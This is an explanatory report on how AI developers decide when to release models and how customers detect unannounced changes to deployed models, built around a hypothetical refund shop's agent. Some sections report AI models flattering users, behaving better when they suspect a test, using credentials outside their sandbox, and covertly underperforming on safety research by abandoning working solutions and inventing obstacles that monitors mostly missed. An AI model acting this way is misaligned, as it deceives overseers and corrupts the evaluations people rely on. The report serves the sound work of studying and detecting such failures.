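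However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. A developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could forecast slower progress, and proving the forecast wrong would take years. Even METR's measurements are hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

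### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The company published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) came out soon after the withdrawal and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later and is much more useful because it explains how the update came to be released.

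Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers had no score to set against the good results. The company launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

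The user trial was probably worse than useless here, because people often enjoy flattery and would tend to rate a more flattering model higher. OpenAI had also given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main signal holding flattery in check. Users' liking for flattery may therefore have caused the fault and also hidden it in the trial.

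OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures looked good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, 17 months later, is consistent with that promise, but it was an easier decision because the model had failed two tests and OpenAI did not have to rely on intuition.

### Models that recognise a test

An alignment test is useful only if the model would behave much the same outside it, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

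This could make a threshold unreliable. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test cases and will release the model if it misbehaves in no more than 3% of them. The model suspects a test in 960 cases and behaves perfectly in all of them, but it misbehaves in 20 of the other 40. Its overall rate is 2%, so it passes. If real tasks never make it suspicious, it could misbehave in half of them.

The 96% figure doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. The developer also has few cases without voiced suspicion to compare against. With only 40 such cases, a misbehaviour rate of 50% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, and those cases may be unusual in other ways. The model might also suspect a test without writing it down.

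This makes Anthropic's own results harder to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's isolation. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if both models were equally likely to treat the scenarios as real. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models. It also acknowledged that this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict.

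One way developers respond is to make tests more like real work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays records of its staff using Codex and looks at how a new model behaves in the same situations. Such a test should be harder for a model to recognise than an invented one, though it mostly covers things that staff already ask for.

A second approach is to interfere with the model's internal workings so that it stops thinking about tests. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, according to the system card released with the model. This is direct evidence that recognising a test can improve a score, at least for that model. Developers can also use this method to estimate the size of the effect, although the interference may change the model in other ways.

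The third reply is that a developer does not have to rely on any single test. OpenAI combines alignment tests with isolation, limits on misuse and monitoring, so that one layer can catch what another misses. This design is sensible, and the monitors have caught real breaches of isolation, but its success depends on how well the monitors detect the behaviour that the tests miss.

### Scores that are lower than they should be

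OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

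The model did not report that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Astra had done very well on earlier alignment tests. One test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Astra could be the most aligned in respecting security restrictions and still have a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

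Underperformance would be especially serious in tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company adds safeguards if a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that could complete 70%, but lost the same proportion of its score as Astra did, would score about 44% and stay below the threshold. OpenAI's experiment compared descriptions of research work, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the task, so it doesn't show that Astra underperforms on dangerous-capability tests.

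OpenAI makes the fair point in reply that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. A developer can see an open refusal in the results and decide what to do about it, but has no such warning when a low score looks like an honest attempt.

OpenAI found the gap by giving the model the same work under two descriptions, and a developer could routinely do the same with its capability tests. A large gap would mean that the lower score doesn't show what the model can do.

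### Numbers and judgement

A precise threshold lets outsiders see when a company has broken its own rule. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company reported finishing one round three days late. Nobody would have noticed a three-day delay under a rule that required "regular" evaluations. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because it thought the short deadline led to rushed tests.

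Under the same policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but this margin turned out to be unusable. Anthropic later said that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and it had used rough estimates instead.

Precise tests also become too easy as models improve. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The replacement test uses only 20 flaws, so each one is worth five percentage points.

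Thresholds that need judgement hold up better as models change. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't depend on any one benchmark, and its experts could take account of a complete attack that benchmark scores hadn't predicted. But the company has to decide how many systems count as "many", and it has a product to sell. OpenAI is trying to make such decisions more disciplined. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company should have to document its safety argument before it continues any training run of the kind it paused in August. The paper says OpenAI is still working towards a full safety case, like those in aviation and nuclear power.

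The best rule is probably to hold back any model that fails a set test, whatever anybody thinks of it, and to allow testers who are uneasy about a model to hold it back even if it passes every test. This rule would have delayed the GPT-4o update, probably by a few weeks.

The threshold would also hold back some good models, especially if the tests are poor. The people who want to release such a model shouldn't be able to loosen the threshold, for the same reason that the team running the shop's agent shouldn't be able to raise its own spending limit.

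## What counts as a change in the model upstream

A developer can keep changing a model, and the systems that deliver it, long after deciding to release it. The upstream trigger in the refund shop's first draft fires only when the provider sends a notice. To write a better trigger, the shop needs to know which kinds of change could alter its results and which of those a provider is likely to announce.

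An upstream change is a change to the model, or to the provider's systems around it, that can alter a customer's results. It may well be an improvement and still cause problems for the customer. The *Change Log* (2026) of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, records that a May 2024 update raised its chat model's score on a test of following instructions from 63.9% to 77.6%. Suppose the refund agent's prompt says to ask for a photo of any damage, and the old model usually skipped this when the shopper had already described the problem well. A model that follows instructions more closely would ask every time, which would make runs longer and annoy shoppers.

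### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a model version with its own name, which the provider says it will not reuse for a different version. An alias is a name that the provider may later point at a different version. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and advised customers to use the full dated name in production.

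Customers can't always tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its identifiers in early 2026, starting with the 4.6 generation. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 therefore refers to a snapshot, even though it has the same format as claude-sonnet-4-5, which is an alias. The shop has to look up each name it uses.

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive model versions between May 2024 and December 2025. A customer who tested a workflow on the version of 22 September 2025 was using a different one a week later, without changing any code.

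DeepSeek published the version and date of each of these moves, so they were not silent. An upstream change is silent if the provider has not told those affected what changed, in which version and when. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but requires the disclosure to be public. For the shop, an email to customers is enough.

A change can also be silent without the provider meaning to hide it. Some of the most damaging changes are faults, and a provider can't announce a fault it doesn't know about.

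### Where changes happen

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people reach it.

The model layer consists mainly of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A provider can change them by training the model further or by storing them less precisely to save memory, which is called quantization. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format with about four bits per weight. Another host, Groq, serves the same model without disclosing its precision. Both hosts start from the same published weights, but their customers may get different answers.

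Precision also matters when the model calculates. A model chooses each token by comparing probabilities, and two of them can be almost equal. Suppose the refund agent is about to write its decision and gives "approve" a probability of 49.90% and "refuse" 49.85%. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes calculating such probabilities in a 16-bit number format called bf16. Just below 50%, the values this format can represent are about 0.2 percentage points apart, so both probabilities round to 49.80% and the two tokens are tied. If one part of the software uses the more precise figures and another uses the rounded ones, they can identify different tokens as the most likely.

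The system layer includes the provider's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), safety filters, search tools, the router that sends each request to a server or model, and the reasoning budget, which limits how long the model works on a problem before answering.

This layer can have a large effect. In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safety filters, for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a filter stopped it and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task. If the refund agent's accuracy fell by the same 3.7 points, it would make 74 more wrong decisions a day.

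The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface (API), which customers' software uses. A manager who tests the refund policy in the chatbot may be using a different model version and system prompt from the company's software. In July 2026, for example, DeepSeek upgraded V4 Flash in its API but not the models in its app or on its website.

Cloud companies that host other developers' models add more places where a model can change. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Retirement dates can also differ between the developer and the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

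A fixed model name therefore doesn't guarantee fixed behavior. In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that snapshots with the same date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". Its current documentation now promises only that the weights stay fixed for each identifier, and warns that the router, safety filters and sampling logic (the software that picks each token) can change. Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently.

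A snapshot is still worth using because it rules out a planned replacement of the whole model under the same name, but the shop shouldn't treat an unchanged name as evidence that nothing has changed.

### What providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much providers disclose about changes after release. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. Its 29 questions about the nine providers cover topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. The answers had to come from public documents, terms of service or ordinary use of the API.

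| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in its model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety evaluations | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin to one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently leads to | 2 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to the version it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

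The last row shows zero because customers can't confirm that the many evaluation results providers publish describe the model they are using. For instance, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to an exception, stating that its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust the company that the API serves that snapshot with the same filters and system prompt. Companies disclose even less about their chatbots. Seven of the nine run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

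One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently. A second rater might have disagreed about borderline items, such as whether a provider's documentation promises a fixed version. The zero is probably more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples and recorded the near misses.

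The Scorecard measures disclosure, so it can't show how often providers change their models. A company with poor documentation might rarely change its models. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, but that doesn't mean its models are the most stable.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone alters the files, the code changes. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link between a name and a model in their sample. With a closed model, though, a customer would still have to trust the provider to run the files that match the code, and the hash would not cover the router in front of the model.

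They also found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. That count depends on a broad reading, because five of the six are included for clauses against building competing products. A shop that measures its own refund agent is not really competing with OpenAI. Cohere's terms are more of a problem for customers because they prohibit using the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes".

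### Four cases

A customer would want to know whether the provider disclosed a change and whether users could see it when it affected them. The customer would also want to know whether the change was intentional, because a provider cannot give notice of an accidental one.

| Case | Intended? | Announced? | Visible to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's server faults, August to September 2025 | No | Only afterwards | Sometimes, as strange output |
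| Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Yes, but much of the damage was not | One at the time, all three afterwards | One, through a message in the product |
| Claude Fable 5's limit on AI development work, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, in the system card | No, until Anthropic changed it |
| DeepSeek's plan to replace V4 Pro, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, four days ahead | Mainly through a lower bill, had it gone ahead |

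Only the server faults and two of the Claude Code changes were clearly silent while they lasted. The Fable 5 safeguard is harder to classify, because Anthropic had disclosed it but users couldn't tell when it was operating.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's router began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault much worse, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the worst hour, on 31 August.

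The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. This helps to explain why some users complained bitterly and others noticed nothing. If the refund agent had used Sonnet 4 in that hour, about one run in six could have been misrouted from start to finish while the others were normal. If the router had chosen a server separately for each of a run's ten calls, about five runs in six would have included at least one misrouted call.

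A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid this change on 2 September.

The remaining fault came from an attempt to fix the precision problem described above. In December 2024, Anthropic had discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether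 debugging tools were on.

None of this involved new weights or a new name. The routing fault also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. It could therefore have affected two customers using the same snapshot at very different rates, despite the promise that snapshots were identical on every platform.

### Three changes to Claude Code

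The changes of March and April 2026 were deliberate. They affected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, its Cowork product, and its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and reasons.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because in high mode the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. It told users through a message in the product. Claude Code seemed less intelligent to many of them, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days later.

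On 26 March it tried to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive. The problem lasted 15 days.

Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so on 16 April the company added an instruction to the prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the model's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

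Goldman (2026) writes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic rolled out the Claude Code changes quietly. That isn't quite right for the change in effort, which users could read about and reverse. It fits the other two changes better, since Anthropic doesn't mention announcing either at the time.

The API was unaffected throughout, so if the shop's harness called the model directly, its refunds would not have changed. If the shop had built the agent with the Agent SDK, the deletion bug could have caused serious problems. For example, if the agent asked a shopper for a photo and got it two hours later, it might from then on have lost track of its earlier reasoning on every turn and looked up the same order again. That would have raised the shop's bill even though the model name and prompt were the same.

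### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Six changes got through Anthropic's extensive testing. In 2025, this was partly because the affected requests were mixed in with many more normal ones. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less accurate than normal ones and made up 0.8% of the total, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points, far too little to stand out on a test with a standard error of one point. In the worst hour, it would have fallen by 3.2 points. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty step didn't always produce a wrong final answer.

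The tests also ran in the wrong place, since an evaluation sent to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Users noticed the problems before tests detected them, but their complaints were hard to interpret. The first reports, in early August, looked like ordinary grumbling, and the company opened its investigation only in late August. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, making the problems harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers, because it had seemed routine.

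The three changes in 2026 reached users for different reasons. Anthropic's tests did show that the lower reasoning effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company decided that this was a good trade-off, but it misjudged what users wanted.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which are rare in testing. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

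Anthropic tested the word limit internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran. When the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A provider can test carefully and still not test for what a particular customer needs, such as the shop's refund policy, which no evaluation at Anthropic covers.

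### A safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give weaker answers, without telling the user, when asked for help developing frontier AI models, such as designing the hardware to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. To weaken an answer, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it was running, or fine-tune a small part of the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

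The company had therefore disclosed, in a 319-page document, what the safeguard did, which model had it and since when. That makes the safeguard hard to call silent by the definitions above. But a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell from this disclosure whether the safeguard had weakened the answer or the model had done badly on its own.

AI researchers were furious. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and that critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The company reversed its position the next day. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust enough to withstand people probing for ways around them. Invisible ones can target requests more narrowly,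 which had allowed the company to launch quickly with few false alarms.

That is a real advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms without it. For a customer running a workflow, though, a visible false alarm is usually better, because the customer can report it or send the request to another model.

The replacement safeguard was itself an upstream change, and it works differently in the apps and the API. In the apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. In the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason, but customers can choose to have another model answer instead. Under the default, an API workflow that used to receive a weak answer might now receive no answer.

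### A replacement that DeepSeek called off

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and announced that it would phase out its larger model, V4 Pro. From 04:00 UTC on 14 September, it would send every request for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price until V4.1 Pro was available. DeepSeek told API users that V4.1 Flash was better on "all key metrics", in a notice reposted by lionkor (2026) in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*.

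DeepSeek's own figures don't support that. V4.1 Flash scored higher on several coding and agent tests, such as DeepSWE (74.2 against 62.7). But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 36.8 without tools, while V4 Pro had scored 42.7 in August. A customer who used V4 Pro for such questions could have got worse answers under the same name, at a lower price.

The notice was clear but short, running from Thursday the 10th to Monday the 14th. The shop's first draft gives its engineer two working days after a notice to run the reference set. If the notice had arrived on Thursday afternoon, the engineer would have had until Monday afternoon, hours after the switch.

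The switch never happened. DeepSeek now says in its change log that it will keep V4 Pro available after 14 September "in response to user demand", with billing unchanged. Yotta Labs, which sells access to competing services, reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) that the reversal came before the deadline. DeepSeek lists the reversal under 10 September, the day of the original announcement, so customers can't tell from the log when the plan changed.

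DeepSeek retired the smaller V4 Flash on 10 September and immediately sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. That name had already moved from a preview to a retrained version on 31 July, so it pointed to three different models in under five months. CloudBase, a cloud platform that offers DeepSeek's models, told customers to move from its older V4 Flash to the 31 July version by 27 September, or it would switch them automatically. By that deadline, DeepSeek's own API had stopped serving that version.

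### Why providers don't leave models alone

Customers who have tested a workflow often want the model to stay exactly as it was, but providers have good reasons to refuse. Each old model takes up expensive hardware, and a more efficient model can serve more people on the same hardware. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. Many customers also ask for faster replies and lower costs.

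Some changes are repairs that nobody would want to postpone, but even a repair can alter results. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic replaced its approximate method of finding likely tokens with an exact one, and warned that a few customers might need to readjust one of their sampling settings.

Users often suspect that providers secretly weaken their models when demand is high. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of the 2025 faults is consistent with that denial, but outsiders can't confirm the account. The reduced reasoning effort in March 2026 also shows that a company can knowingly give users slightly worse answers in exchange for speed without changing the model.

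The reason for a model change matters to the shop mostly because it affects the chance of a warning. A provider retiring a model to save money can give notice weeks ahead, and the shop should choose one that promises to. A provider closing a security hole may prefer to say nothing until it has finished, since a warning would also reach attackers. If the change is caused by a bug, the shop may notice it before the provider does.

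## How a customer can detect an unannounced change

The shop can't count on its provider to announce changes, so it needs its own way to detect them. It could ask the model the same question every day and compare the answers. Because even an unchanged model often answers the same question differently, the shop has to tell a real change from random variation.

### Same model or changed model

Much of the variation is deliberate, because a model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because the provider processes many customers' requests together, and batch size and hardware slightly affect the arithmetic. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

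Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Let P be the distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts at one time, and Q the distribution at a later time:

- H₀: P = Q (nothing has changed)
- H₁: P ≠ Q (something has changed)

The shop can't see P or Q, only samples from each, so any test will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real change. If the model passes, the shop knows only that the test found no difference on those prompts with that many samples.

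A customer using an open-weight model can download the original weights, run them and compare the answers with the provider's. With a closed model, the customer can compare new answers only with earlier ones it has saved, so it has to start saving them before anything goes wrong.

### Comparing answers

The simplest method is to run the same benchmark repeatedly. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is little for a shop that spends $840 a day on its agent, but a lot for volunteers who want to monitor hundreds of models. A benchmark also discards most of the evidence of a change, because it records only whether each answer was right.

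Model Equality Testing uses the text itself. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both periods, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. The distance between the periods is:

distance = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

Suppose two old answers typically match at 12 of 50 positions, as do two new ones, but an old answer and a new one match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas an unchanged model would give about zero. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the customer shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles reach 6, the p-value is 0.008, which is strong evidence of a change.

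With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, including quantization, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models, at under $1 per test. (An endpoint here is one model served by one company.) They found that 11 gave different answers from the published weights, and some differed as much as if the company had swapped in another model. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

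### Reading token probabilities

Some providers return log probabilities along with the answer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. A single request can return these figures for up to 20 possible tokens, which gives far more information than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times in each period. They average each token's log probability within each period, then take the mean absolute difference between the periods across all tokens. If three tokens averaged −0.7, −1.2 and −2.5 in the earlier period and −0.8, −1.0 and −3.1 in the later one, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.3. They then calculate a p-value by shuffling, as before.

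A test based on log probabilities can detect very small changes. In the laboratory, it detected a single step of fine-tuning (further training on one example). When some of a model's weights were removed, it worked reliably once about a thousandth were missing. A repeated algebra benchmark needed a sixteenth to be missing, and Model Equality Testing needed half.

The team then tracked 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They counted a change only if the mean difference was above 1.0 (probabilities moving by a factor of about 2.7) and far outside the endpoint's recent variation. This rule probably missed many small changes.

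Open-weight models also took up most of the monitoring time. The endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure were probably all closed models. If so, closed models had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every four years, and none of the three were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other endpoints had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every year.

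None of the providers the team contacted confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them. Parameter support can also differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page.

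### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get close to this sensitivity without using any probabilities. They use border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer. Rounding creates many exact ties, as it did with "approve" and "refuse" in the example of 16-bit numbers.

The method has four steps:

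1. Send many very short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep any prompt whose first token varies.
2. Sample five of these prompts 50 times each, to record how often each token normally appears.
3. At each later check, sample the same five prompts three times each, again at the lowest temperature.
4. Compare the results. If a token that used to appear about half the time has vanished, the tie has probably broken, which means something has changed.

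The low temperature makes a tied prompt sensitive. A model gives each token a score, and if the scores of the top two differ by g, the leader's probability at temperature T is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose an update separates the logits of two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the shop would need over 100,000 samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

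The same formula shows why ordinary prompts don't work. A small change in g moves p by p(1 − p)/T per unit, and the variance of a single sample is p(1 − p). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = p(1 − p)/T²

If two tokens tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token clearly leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The paper proves a general version of this result for any number of tokens.

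### False alarms from tied tokens

A token can also be missing from the samples by chance when the model hasn't changed. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples all show the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. Assuming the shop's five prompts are independent, an alarm raised whenever this happened on any of them would go off in 76% of checks on an unchanged model. It would happen on all five at once with probability 0.25⁵, or in about one in 1,000 checks.

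The paper's experiments use an average distance across the prompts. For each prompt, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If two tokens each had a 50% share before, the distance is 1/6 when three new samples split two to one between them, and 1/2 when all three are the same token. An average of 0.5 over five such prompts means that every prompt returned only one token, unless tokens not seen before have appeared.

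One false alarm in 1,000 checks is still too many if the checks run hourly, because it means eight or nine false alarms a year. The shop can repeat any failed check, which reduces the rate to about one in a million. The actual rate will be somewhat higher, because requests sent at the same moment may reach the same server and give the same answer.

The shop could also raise the alarm when at least four of the five prompts collapse. That would catch changes that leave one tie intact, but an unchanged model would then cause a false alarm in one check out of 64.

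### How well the methods compare

The papers measure accuracy by ROC AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen changed model a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are real.

| Method | What the customer needs | Cost per year | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark (100 algebra questions) | Answers | $332 | 0.88 |
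| Model Equality Testing, normal temperature | Answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Model Equality Testing, lowest temperature | Answers and control of the temperature | $67 | 0.88 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | The first token and control of the temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. Both lowest-temperature results come from the 2026 paper and the rest from the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper used fewer models and a different range of alterations, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Its costs cover only one answer per prompt each hour, although each comparison uses ten new answers. The $2.20 for border inputs covers a complete check every hour.

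The method's advantage over the best rival that also relies only on answers is therefore mostly its lower price. That rival's ROC AUC was only 0.61 when run for about $2.20 a year. All these tests used fairly small models that the researchers had altered themselves, and many of the alterations were too slight to matter to a customer.

In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Although this change was announced, a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

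The team counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. A broken 50–50 tie scores only 0.5, so this rule may have missed some changes. It is also too slow for the shop, which can't wait four days for an alarm.

Border inputs also can't be found on every endpoint. In a later search of 131 cheap endpoints, the team found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thoroughly it searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens when Anthropic served it, but the team found none in about 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon's Bedrock. The method doesn't work on some newer models. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature the customer sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

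### Fixed prompts and resellers

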